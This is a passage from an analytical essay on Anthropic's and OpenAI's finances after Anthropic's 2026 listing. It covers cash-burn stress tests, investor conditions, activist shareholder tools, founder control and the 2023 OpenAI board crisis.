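Anthropic would get through the first year comfortably even if it lost half its revenue. The danger comes later, when new data centers open and Anthropic has to start paying rent on them. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals will average $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything, so $117 billion a year for all the deals is plausible. To cover that and its other costs, Anthropic would need about $148 billion of revenue a year, slightly more than twice its third-quarter pace.

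Revenue grew 47 percent in that quarter, so even the flat case is quite pessimistic. If the calculation started from October's rate of $81 billion instead, Anthropic would have about $96 billion left after three years of flat revenue, and the shortfall in the halved case would shrink to $26 billion. Costs would also fall with revenue. Anthropic spends about 19 cents of each dollar of revenue on marketing and on fees to the partners that resell its models, so losing half its customers might save it up to $6.4 billion a year. It could also cancel the xAI agreements.

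The test is also too generous because it leaves out the agreements without a fixed price and any contracts Anthropic signs from now on. More importantly, if revenue halved, creditors would make the same calculation within weeks rather than wait until 2029, and Anthropic would have to negotiate long before it ran out of cash. Broadcom's $42 billion would almost cover the $46 billion gap, but after losing half its revenue Anthropic would probably have missed the contract's revenue conditions, and it would be borrowing at 13 percent.

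In 2027 Anthropic could hold back the finished model, worth $10 billion a year, for twelve months and still have well over $170 billion at the end, even if its revenue halved. In 2029 the same decision could determine whether it met its next rent payment, though the directors' legal duties and the trustees' powers would be the same in both years.

### OpenAI would run short sooner

OpenAI is still private, so the only figures for its finances are unaudited ones that reporters got from investor presentations and people who know the accounts. These figures have also changed a great deal. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* gives three successive forecasts of cash burn, the amount by which a company's spending exceeds the money it takes in. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, relays the most recent forecast from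 The Information.

| Forecast or report from | Burn in 2026 | Burn in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | $8 billion | $20 billion |
| Autumn 2025 | $17 billion | $35 billion |
| Early 2026 | $25 billion | $57 billion |
| December 2026 | $45 billion | $40 billion |

The forecast total for the two years hardly changed, rising from $82 billion to $85 billion, although the headlines in December were about the jump to $45 billion, some 80 percent above the previous forecast. The new total depends on OpenAI meeting its new forecast for 2027, which requires its revenue to triple, from $35 billion to about $105 billion.

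OpenAI's plans up to 2030 depend on growth in the same way. In September the Financial Times described a July presentation that forecast $840 billion of revenue from 2026 to 2030. OpenAI planned to spend $856 billion on compute and $262 billion on everything else, burning $278 billion in total (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*). In February it had given investors a compute target of about $600 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Even so, its burn forecast fell from $305 billion in May to $278 billion in July.

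By those projections, the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in March will run out by 2028, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026). It would run out sooner if revenue stopped growing. After OpenAI burns $45 billion in 2026, $77 billion would be left. If OpenAI spent as planned in 2027 but revenue stayed at $35 billion, it would burn $110 billion that year and use up the $77 billion by about September. If revenue halved instead, the $77 billion would last until August.

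This calculation is even rougher than the one for Anthropic. It ignores the cash OpenAI already had in March and any money it has raised since, and it assumes OpenAI cannot change its spending plan. Some of the plan is certainly optional, though OpenAI's reported payment commitments of about $750 billion up to 2030 suggest that much of it is not. Still, these details would not close the gap between the two companies. If revenue stayed flat, Anthropic's money would last more than three years and OpenAI's less than one.

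OpenAI also has fewer ways to raise money. It has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive, according to Dina. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, and Mowshowitz puts the yield on its junior debt at around 8.5 percent. Nairametrics reported in early November that OpenAI had secured $11 billion at its $1.25 trillion valuation, but a month later it was still trying to complete the $20 billion round. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list at a lower valuation.

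If OpenAI runs short of money, Altman could therefore lose control of the IPO's timing. New private funding would have let OpenAI wait another quarter or two, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by The Straits Times' *OpenAI projects burning through $354 billion by 2030*. If private investors don't provide enough, OpenAI may have to sell shares to the public in 2027, whether or not the safety worries he cited in September have eased.

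### When investors set conditions

OpenAI has already accepted money on terms tied to its structure. When it raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, the investors gave it two years to become a for-profit business. If it failed, their investment would become debt, according to Engadget's *OpenAI’s new for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions*. OpenAI, which lost around $5 billion in 2024, would then have owed those investors $6.6 billion.

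Two months after that round, OpenAI said that it needed more capital than it had imagined and that investors at this scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". The investors objected to the structure that the founders had designed to keep profit subordinate to the mission.

The Japanese group SoftBank, which led the next round in March 2025, set a tighter deadline. It announced that the planned $40 billion could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year. In September, *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* (Weber and Renbarger, 2025) said the unfinished conversion was becoming "a real threat" to OpenAI. Microsoft, which had invested nearly $14 billion, also had leverage because OpenAI needed its approval for the new structure.

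OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, two months before SoftBank's deadline and a year before the deadline that had been set earlier. Investors got the ordinary stock they had asked for. As far as the reports show, they had not made their money conditional on removing the nonprofit. When the attorneys general insisted that the nonprofit stay in control, the investors still accepted the deal.

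The episode is weaker evidence of coercion than the deadlines suggest, because OpenAI's managers also wanted the change. Managers who already favor a new structure may welcome an investor's deadline, since they can then tell critics that the money depends on the change. The evidence would be stronger if managers had opposed the investors' terms and accepted them only because they were running out of cash.

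The known conditions in Anthropic's contracts concern revenue, capacity and prompt payment, not the Trust. At least one limits a supplier, Amazon, which agreed to cap its stake at 12 percent. But OpenAI's investors became more demanding as it asked for more money, and Anthropic has not yet had to raise money in a bad year.

### What the IPO money changes

Anthropic's listing makes it less likely to run short of money soon. In the stress test, the new money delays the day Anthropic runs out of cash by about a year if revenue halves and by about a year and a half if revenue stays flat. Unlike lenders, shareholders also cannot ask for their money back. Anthropic told investors that an IPO could give it more freedom in choosing its equipment and its sources of funding. The figures support this, since the next year's commitments fell from 54 percent of its cash before the listing to 28 percent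 afterwards.

The opposite worry is that a company with more money makes bigger commitments. The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026) predicts that Anthropic will use its cash to lock in more computing power. If it signs more contracts like those with Google and Amazon, each will add payments that it would still owe during a pause, and the extra year could disappear even if revenue doesn't fall. Little of the $900.9 billion can be blamed on the listing so far, because Anthropic had disclosed almost all of it before selling shares to the public. Anthropic may have signed some of those contracts because it expected an IPO to help pay for them, but the filings do not show whether it did.

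Anthropic has indicated that this was probably its last sale of new shares for the foreseeable future, partly because a listed company can borrow more easily. Most of the outside money it raises would then be debt. If a shareholder dislikes a delayed release and sells the stock, Anthropic loses no cash. But a lender can write a revenue target into the contract, as Broadcom did, and charge more or demand early repayment if Anthropic misses it.

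For the next year or two, the relief is probably larger than the added pressure, because the cash has arrived and most of the rent is not yet due. After that, the balance will depend on the contracts Anthropic signs. Its agreements with xAI show that some suppliers will let a customer leave on 90 days' notice, although they may charge more for this or keep the same right for themselves. A board that expected to need a pause could decide that such terms were worth paying for.

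## What activist shareholders can do to a company they cannot outvote

Unlike lenders, activist shareholders have no contract to enforce. They seldom own more than a few percent of a company, so they have to win over people with more votes. Directors who expect to lose a vote often give in before it is held. Anthropic's directors have little reason to expect a loss, because the founders' share carries 50.1 percent of the general vote. The Foundation chooses OpenAI's directors, whatever other shareholders want. But activists can also use tools that don't depend on votes, such as lawsuits and short selling.

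### Private talks

A campaign usually starts when an investor asks for a change in a letter or a meeting. The directors then have to guess how many other shareholders agree. At two companies known for their social missions, the board replaced the chief executive before shareholders had voted on anything.

Etsy, the online marketplace, went public in 2015 as a certified "B Corp", a label that the nonprofit B Lab gives to companies that meet its social and environmental standards. On 2 May 2017 Black-and-White Capital, a hedge fund with about 2 percent of the stock, urged Etsy in a public letter to cut costs and consider selling itself. The same day, Etsy announced that it had replaced its chief executive, Chad Dickerson, and was cutting 80 jobs. By the end of June it had cut more than a fifth of its workforce. In November the new chief executive, Josh Silverman, let the certification lapse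 because B Lab would have required Etsy to become a public benefit corporation to keep it. It is hard to tell how much of this the fund caused, since the board had clearly settled on a new chief executive before the letter and had disappointing results to explain.

The French food company Danone had gone further than Etsy and written its mission into its articles. In June 2020 its shareholders approved, with more than 99 percent of the votes cast, making it an *entreprise à mission*, a legal status that requires social goals, a committee to monitor them and an outside check on progress. But Danone's shares were lagging those of Nestlé and Unilever, and Bluebell Capital, a London fund with a very small stake, wanted to replace Emmanuel Faber, the chair and chief executive. Artisan Partners, with about 3 percent, also pressed for new leadership. On 1 March 2021 the board agreed to look for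 a new chief executive but kept Faber as chair. That did not satisfy the investors, and on 14 March, less than nine months after the mission vote, the board removed him from both jobs. Danone kept its mission status, but the status had not protected Faber, who had been its main champion.

Neither company had a controlling shareholder or an outside enforcer, so the directors decided both cases on their own judgment. They could see that other investors were unhappy and might vote them out at a later meeting.

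An investor who wanted Anthropic to replace Dario Amodei could ask the board to do it, but could not threaten to vote out directors who refused. The Trust's directors don't need investors' votes to stay on the board, and the other three need the founders' votes. The investor could still persuade directors with a good argument or new information. At OpenAI, investors could remove some directors with a large enough vote, but the more immediate threat is that they could refuse to put in more money. For now, private talks with investors probably influence OpenAI more than Anthropic.

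### Proposals under a rule the SEC wants to abolish

A shareholder who cannot persuade a company in private can ask the other shareholders to vote on a proposal. Under the SEC's Rule 14a-8, a listed company must print an eligible proposal of up to 500 words in its proxy statement, the document it sends shareholders before a meeting. The proposer must have held shares worth at least $2,000 for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one. The company can leave out a proposal on certain grounds, such as that it concerns "ordinary business". Most proposals are only requests, though companies can feel pressure to take them seriously (Attanayake, 2026, *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies*).

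The holding periods prevent Anthropic's new investors from submitting proposals for now. Someone who bought 258 shares at the first day's close, for about $25,000, will qualify on 19 November 2027, probably in time for the 2028 annual meeting. Someone who bought $2,000 worth must wait until November 2029. Employees and early investors who already held voting shares might qualify sooner, if the time they held them while the company was private counts.

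Rule 14a-8 may be gone by then, because the SEC proposed on 16 September 2026 to rescind it. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) argues that the rule exceeds the agency's legal authority and that state law and companies' own documents should settle the matter. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescission Of Rule 14a-8* (2026) expected the comment period to end around 20 November, the day after Anthropic's debut. The law firm A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026) considers a final decision unlikely to affect the 2027 annual meetings and expects lawsuits if the SEC rescinds the rule.

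Without the rule, an activist could still raise a proposal at a meeting but would generally have to prepare and distribute separate voting materials, as Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026) explains. The company could also use the proxies it had collected to vote against the proposal, except where a shareholder had ticked a box to forbid it. A large pension fund could afford such a campaign, but someone with 258 shares could not.

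SEC staff used to tell companies whether they would object to leaving out a particular shareholder proposal, but for the 2026 season they stopped judging whether exclusions were justified. A&O Shearman counted 627 proposals that season, 19 percent fewer than in 2025, including 141 on social issues, down about a third. Six proposers sued over exclusions, which almost nobody had done in the previous 50 years. New York pension funds brought one of the suits after AT&T left out their proposal on workforce diversity data, and AT&T soon agreed to include it.

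National Law Review's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Shareholder Proposal Rule and Modernize Proxy Solicitation* (2026) reports that SEC staff stopped answering companies' requests altogether in August. A&O Shearman writes that the SEC will keep the 2026 process for 2027. On either account, Anthropic would decide whether a proposal about releasing models was ordinary business, and the proposer would have to persuade a federal judge that Anthropic was wrong.

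If a shareholder proposal reached a vote at Anthropic, the founders would decide the outcome because, as KSL reports, their special share also counts on such proposals. The vote count would still show what other shareholders thought. Suppose a proposal asks for outside testing of every new model, all shareholders vote, and it wins 60 percent of the votes not cast by the controlling holder. For this example, the table adds the founders' own Class A shares to their special share and assumes that votes at OpenAI follow ownership.

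| Company | Votes of the controlling holder | Official support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 56% | 26% | Fails |
| Meta | About 61% | 23% | Fails |
| OpenAI after an $80 billion listing | About 21% | 47% | Fails narrowly |
| A company with no controlling holder | None | 60% | Passes |

Outside shareholders could not pass the proposal at Anthropic or Meta if the controlling holder opposed it, even if they all voted for it. At OpenAI, a little over 63 percent of the votes not held by the Foundation would be enough. The Foundation's control over appointments therefore does not protect OpenAI from losing an advisory vote, unless the company's prospectus turns out to give someone extra voting power. An official result of 26 percent support at Anthropic would look like a clear defeat, but reporters could subtract the founders' votes and find that most other shareholders had backed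 the proposal.

While OpenAI stays private, its shareholders have no right under Rule 14a-8 to put a proposal on the ballot.

### Withheld votes and contested seats

Shareholders can also target individual directors. In a withhold campaign, activists ask other investors not to vote for a director who is standing for election, without offering a rival. In a proxy contest, they nominate their own candidates. Since 2022, SEC rules have put both sides' candidates on the same proxy card, which lets shareholders vote for a mix of the two. The rules also require the challenger to solicit holders of at least 67 percent of the voting power.

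According to KSL, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan make up the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board. Investors worried about safety can't vote against either man, because the Trust elects both. The general vote covers Dario Amodei, board chair Daniela Amodei and one other director. If a large share of investors withheld their votes from the Amodeis, it would embarrass them, but they would keep their seats with the founders' support.

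*Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* (Jarvis, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that voting shareholders may find it difficult to replace directors and managers. This understates the difficulty as long as the founders agree with one another.

An investor could try to remove the Trust instead. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), dissolving it requires approval from all seven founders and a majority of the shareholders with voting rights. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could use this route to neutralize the trustees in a dispute over a model's safety. An activist could not start the process without the founders, and any one founder could stop it. This requirement is much stricter than the one for an ordinary vote, in which four founders can direct the special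 share.

Even after the founders' share ends, taking back the Trust's seats would need the votes of 85 percent of all Class A shares, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO: Oversubscription proves appetite, not understanding* (2026), so holders of a little over 15 percent could block it. Unvoted shares would have the same effect as votes against, so an activist with a popular cause could easily fall short because small investors didn't return their ballots.

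OpenAI's shareholders have no board election to contest, because the Foundation appoints the directors. The other shareholders do have the power to remove directors, which might satisfy an investor who objects to a particular director. It would do little for an investor who wants a different strategy, since the Foundation could appoint replacements with the same views.

### Lawsuits about what investors heard

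Securities suits concern whether a company told investors the truth. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares sold under a registration statement can recover losses if it contained a material misstatement or left out something important, without proving that the company meant to mislead them. Investors who rely on the general antifraud rule must show intent or recklessness. Neither kind of suit requires a minimum holding, and a controlling holder cannot vote either down.

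The US Supreme Court ruled in 2023, in a case about the messaging company Slack, that plaintiffs suing under Section 11 must trace their shares to the registration statement they are challenging. The Business Times reports that existing holders could sell up to 316 million Anthropic shares on the first day of trading. Those shares mixed with the ones from the offering, so people who bought on the exchange may be unable to prove that theirs came from the offering. Investors who got their shares directly from the banks should be able to.

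If Anthropic held back a finished model that would earn $10 billion in its first year and its shares fell, investors would have a weak claim that the company had deceived them, since it had warned them in the prospectus that it might do this. The claim would be much stronger if the prospectus had described a safety test that employees were in fact skipping, even if the plaintiffs cared only about their losses.

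A company can face an expensive investor lawsuit over a safety promise that is specific enough to be proven false. Courts usually treat a vague promise to take safety seriously as too general for investors to rely on. The threat of a suit therefore gives managers a reason to keep the precise promises they have already made, but also to make future ones vaguer.

Shareholders can challenge the decision itself through a derivative suit, which they bring on the company's behalf. If they claim that directors failed to balance the mission against other interests, they must meet Delaware's $2 million threshold and overcome its safe harbor. Under an older rule, they must also normally ask the board to sue first, unless they can show that at least half the directors have a disabling conflict or face a substantial likelihood of liability. On a full Anthropic board of seven, that means four directors,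 so showing that the three directors the founders elect have a conflict would not be enough. With one of the Trust's seats empty, as in October, three out of six would be enough.

OpenAI's shareholders can also sue, but until the company lists, they need a far larger stake to bring the balancing claim. Its planned prospectus would be the kind of detailed public statement that Section 11 plaintiffs rely on.

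### Betting on a fall

A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back for less. Someone who sold 10,000 borrowed Anthropic shares at the first day's close of $97.17 and bought them back at $80 would make about $172,000 before borrowing costs. Activist short sellers short the stock first and then publish their reasons, such as evidence that a company has overstated its revenue or that its safety tests don't work.

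The founders cannot use their votes to stop short selling. Anthropic's small public float may discourage it by making shares harder and more expensive to borrow, and a short seller who is wrong can lose far more than the original bet. OpenAI has no listed shares to borrow, but a critic could bet against listed companies that depend on its payments.

Short sellers are unreliable allies for people who care about safety. They have a good reason to look for dangers that the company has hidden, but they would profit just as much from a false alarm.

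### When the owner changes course

The Hershey Trust and the owners of Ben & Jerry's had the votes that activists usually lack. In both cases, the control that protects a company from outsiders also let its owner threaten what others saw as the company's mission.

In 2002 the charitable trust that controls Hershey held about 77 percent of the chocolate company's votes and had more than half of its wealth in Hershey stock. To spread its investments, the trust asked Hershey to look for a buyer. The news broke on 25 July, and Hershey's shares jumped from $62.50 to $78.30. Many people in the town of Hershey feared for their jobs. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, went to the court that supervises charitable trusts, and on 4 September a judge temporarily barred a sale. On 17 September the trustees voted 10 to 7 to drop the plan, although the chewing gum maker Wrigley had offered about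 $12.5 billion.

An outside enforcer decided the case against the wishes of a voting majority. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could play this part at OpenAI because they supervise the Foundation. If Anthropic's Trust and founders agreed on a change that betrayed the mission, outsiders would struggle to find anyone with the power to challenge it in court.

But an enforcer might not defend the mission the founder wrote down. The trust's purpose was to support a school, which would probably have been richer after a sale. Fisher, who was running for governor, argued instead for the town and its jobs. A future attorney general could likewise interpret OpenAI's duty to humanity as a duty to protect local interests, such as by keeping an office open in San Francisco.

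Ben & Jerry's had a contract that was supposed to restrain its owner. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed that an independent board would look after the brand's social mission, while Unilever controlled finances and operations. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories, and several American states responded by pulling pension money out of Unilever. In June 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local licensee, who kept selling in the territories. The independent board sued, failed to get an injunction and settled that December.

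Ben & Jerry's independent board sued again in November 2024, accusing Unilever of silencing it on political issues. In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business as The Magnum Ice Cream Company, keeping a 19.9 percent stake, and the dispute continued with Magnum as the new parent. Directors from the independent board objected to Magnum's plans to appoint new directors. Marrow reports in *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* that the brand's charitable foundation won permission to join the suit in March 2026, after what it said was Magnum's decision to stop funding it. Magnum replied that it remained committed to funding the foundation and that its governance changes were standard.

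On 21 August 2026 a federal judge threw out major parts of Ben & Jerry's lawsuit against Unilever, according to *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (Claims Journal, 2026). Ben & Jerry's co-founder Ben Cohen said in *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) that the dispute was about whether the company would keep taking "stands that not everybody agrees with".

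So far the owner's voting majority has mattered more than the contract. The independent board was responsible for the mission but did not control the money or choose the parent's directors, and it had to persuade a judge each time it disagreed. Anthropic's Trust is better placed because it elects most of the board, which can dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee also relies partly on a contract with the company, but the Foundation can replace the company's directors if they ignore the committee.

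### Returns under founder control, and warnings at Meta

Shares with unequal votes have become more common. In 2025, 41 percent of companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10 percent over the previous 45 years. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, takes these figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. Of the 31 technology companies that went public that year, 15 had more than one class of stock.

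Ritter also found that since 1980, technology companies with two share classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This is evidence against the claim that investors always lose when founders keep control.

Control did not necessarily cause the higher returns. Founders of unusually promising companies can insist on keeping the votes because investors want the shares anyway, while founders of mediocre companies may have to give up votes. Three years is also too short to test the usual worry that entrenched founders stay on after their judgment has declined. And the returns measure gains for shareholders, so they don't measure whether a company kept a promise to the public.

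Anthropic's founders also differ from most founders in Ritter's data because they could end up with very little stock. Lichtenberg says a founder keeps a say over the special share even after giving away 98 percent of their shares. Each founder has about 240 million shares, so that would leave 4.8 million, worth about $466 million at the first day's close. A founder with so much less at stake than today might find it easier to give up revenue for safety, but would also lose less if a bad decision ruined the company. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University who specializes in valuing companies, called the whole design "deviously self-serving", The Business Times reports.

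Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is a recent example of the risks of founder control. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 14 percent of the company but casts about 61 percent of the votes. Investors tried for years to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and the company pushed back. All ten shareholder proposals at its 2026 meeting failed. Three months later, in August, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, according to The Straits Times.

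The investors had identified a real problem early and at almost no cost to Meta, but Zuckerberg could ignore them without risking his position. At Etsy or Danone, directors would have had to consider whether the critics might win the following year. Still, the settlement doesn't prove that the proposals would have prevented the harm. In such proposals, investors usually ask for a report or targets, which a board can produce without changing the product. Many proposals also fail at companies with no controlling shareholder.

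The financial damage may not have taught Meta much either. Its revenue was $64.6 billion in a recent quarter, so the full $18 billion equals about 25 days of sales, which a company can absorb without anyone questioning its founder's control.

Anthropic's seven founders may well listen better than Zuckerberg did, and the Trust's directors could take up an investor's warning that the founders had dismissed. Still, outside shareholders cannot make the founders or the Trust act on a warning about something the founders want to do and the Trust has not noticed.

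### Investors who want more caution

Every publicly known activist campaign around Anthropic's listing asked for more caution rather than faster releases, and the main ones came before trading began.

New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, wrote to Dario Amodei in October asking Anthropic to delay its IPO until it had addressed concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development. Levine oversees pension funds with more than $325 billion in assets, but they had only $7 million in Anthropic, held through private equity funds, according to CNA's *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO*. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic then opened talks with him, but it relies on a single social media post. The listing went ahead about five weeks after the letter.

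SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, urged Morgan Stanley, one of the banks running the offering, to postpone it. On 10 November, SOC also published a letter advising prospective investors to be careful. Investors still ordered several times as many shares as were on offer. Such an appeal can work only if enough buyers stay away, and each buyer who does leaves more shares for the others.

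On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published "MisAnthropic", a statement accusing Anthropic of retreating from its safety commitments. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the signatories included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow. The next day protesters outside the Nasdaq in New York and Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco called on the company to slow down. Bond's *Critics are worried about Anthropic's influence after first day of public trading* (2026) reports that police arrested a handful of people. People could take part in either campaign without owning shares.

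No shareholder proposal, withhold campaign or board contest at Anthropic has become public since the listing. This is only weak evidence that shareholders are content, because the new investors have owned their shares for only a few weeks and cannot yet submit proposals under Rule 14a-8.

The shareholders most likely to change this may be charities funded by the founders, who have pledged to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic equity. On current holdings, that is about 1.36 billion shares, or a tenth of the company. If charities receive those shares and keep them, safety-minded organizations could become some of Anthropic's largest outside shareholders. They could not outvote the founders, but they would easily pass the $2 million threshold to sue over the balancing duty, and they could file proposals if the rule allowing them survives.

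## How the share price and employee equity act on decisions

Activist shareholders have to persuade somebody or go to court, but a falling share price can put pressure on Anthropic's managers directly, because the people who build its models own a large part of the company. Suppose management holds back the finished model that would earn $10 billion in its first year, and investors respond by paying less for the shares. Employees become poorer, some of them leave, and candidates with several offers choose a rival whose shares look more promising. Management needs those people to build the next model, so the next time it considers a delay, it has to weigh the loss of engineers as well as sales.

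Nobody votes at any point in this chain, so the special shares that shield both companies from outside investors do not interrupt it.

On the first day of trading, Anthropic's directors, employees and former employees, apart from the founders, could sell up to a tenth of their holdings, or about 316 million shares. This implies they hold about 3.2 billion shares, which would lose about $63 billion in value if the price fell from $100 to $80. Former employees own some of these shares, but Mowshowitz puts the current staff at only about 5,300.

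The fall would matter most to people who joined recently. Investors paid the equivalent of $5.61 a share in early 2025 and $58.90 in early summer 2026, according to *Anthropic Aktie*, an article on a German stock market site. At $80, an engineer's shares from early 2025 would still be worth about 14 times their original value. For an engineer who joined in early summer 2026, a 70 percent gain would shrink to 36 percent, and someone who received shares at $100 would have a loss. Anthropic had just over 800 employees at one point in 2025, so more than four in five of today's staff have joined since then.

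Companies usually set a new employee's share grant in dollars:

shares granted = value of the grant ÷ share price

A $1 million stock grant takes 10,000 shares at $100 each, or 12,500 at $80. After the price falls, management can still make competitive offers, but only by giving away more of the company. Larger grants to new hires don't help an engineer who received 10,000 shares at $100, now holds $800,000 in stock, and has a $1 million offer from a rival.

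Wealth can also weaken the share price's influence on employees. Someone who has already sold $20 million of stock can afford to stay while the price falls, or to resign because a model seems unsafe.

### How the shares reacted to a delay

One late model should barely move the share price. At the close on 27 November, Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.2 trillion. Losing the model's first year of revenue would cost shareholders less than 1 percent of that, even if every dollar were profit. The price would fall 20 percent only if investors concluded that management would keep delaying models or that customers would leave for good.

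By Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic plans to use its AI to build better AI and expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. An investor who believes this would worry far more about a pause in research than about one late product. According to Axios, public benefit status would hurt the stock most when a dispute drew attention to it, as Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon arguably had.

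The first public test came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the shares rose about 7 percent at the open. They later traded at $106.45, up 15.9 percent, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*. Amodei had written of "costly delays" in launching models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, but investors evidently considered other factors too.

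MarketBeat lists two of them: an analyst had estimated that Anthropic's annualized revenue could approach $89.1 billion by December, and the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes, which obliges funds that track those indexes to buy it. Rumors that Anthropic had not confirmed also spread over the weekend that its AI had found ways to defeat encryption. An investor who believed them might have taken the delay as a sign that the next model was extraordinarily capable.

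The shares were also too volatile for an effect of 1 percent to be detectable. They had fallen as low as $80.01 on 24 November, below the offer price, and MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Price Up 8.3%* reports a high of $123.20 on 3 December. The rise on 30 November is therefore poor evidence that investors reward caution. It does show that a modest delay need not cause a fall, which may make the next delay easier for management to announce. But Anthropic had postponed the start of training, and investors might react differently if it withheld a model that customers were waiting to buy.

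### Five days at OpenAI

The best-known case of employees overturning a board's decision happened at a private company. On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Four of the six directors made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

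OpenAI's directors had the formal power to dismiss Altman because the nonprofit controlled the business and no investor could outvote them. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no board seat, and it learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did. The board said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it and gave no examples. It also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned the same day.

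OpenAI's employees had a lot of money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of their equity at a valuation of about $86 billion, roughly three times the company's valuation early that year. With Altman gone, the sale might fall through or go ahead at a much lower price. Altman said he owned no equity in OpenAI, so the financial pressure on the board came mainly through other people's holdings.

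Talks about Altman's return failed over the weekend. The board reportedly asked Dario Amodei whether he would take over OpenAI and merge it with Anthropic, and he declined. On Sunday night the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. A few hours later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

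On Monday, employees published a letter demanding that the board bring back Altman and Brockman and resign. Otherwise, they might join the two men at Microsoft, which had assured them it had jobs for everyone. About 500 people had signed by the morning, and soon more than 700 of the roughly 770 employees had. Sutskever signed too and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. Microsoft's technology chief then promised to match the pay of anyone who joined.

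Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced a deal in principle for Altman's return. D'Angelo kept his board seat, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. Employees sold their equity early the next year at a valuation of at least $80 billion.

### Did money defeat the board?

On one account, employee equity led OpenAI's board to reverse a decision. Four directors with undisputed legal authority removed the chief executive, and within five days employees who were about to be paid for their shares had forced them to take him back. The employees' threat to resign was credible because Microsoft had offered to hire them, so they could leave together without giving up their salaries. If this account is right, a board that answers only to a mission can do little against employees who own equity and can all resign.

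Others blame the directors, who gave employees no explanation they could judge, did not prepare investors, and had no successor the staff would accept. Mira Murati, their first interim chief executive, signed the letter. OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. In March 2024 the firm concluded that the board had been entitled to dismiss Altman but that his conduct had not required it. It also found that the board had acted in haste and without a full inquiry, and that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

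OpenAI published only a summary of that review. Toner later described more serious problems than the board had mentioned at the time. She said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. Even by her account, the directors did not dismiss him for refusing to delay a particular model, so the case was not purely a conflict between safety and profit.

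The two explanations are compatible. Almost any employee had a reason to sign: some wanted the sale, some admired Altman, some feared that the company would collapse, and few would have wanted to be among the last 70 who hadn't signed. It is impossible to tell from the letter how much each motive mattered. Money was probably one reason the staff united so quickly, and hardly anyone took the board's side because it stayed silent. A dismissal for a documented safety reason, with a respected successor ready, would be a better test, but no AI company has had one.

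Anthropic's Trust could face the same difficulty. Its directors could vote Dario Amodei out, but they could not make the company's 5,300 employees keep working for his replacement. Anthropic has also given employees special votes on certain changes to its structure. OpenAI's staff helped bring Sam Altman back in 2023 without such votes.

### When Anthropic's insiders can sell

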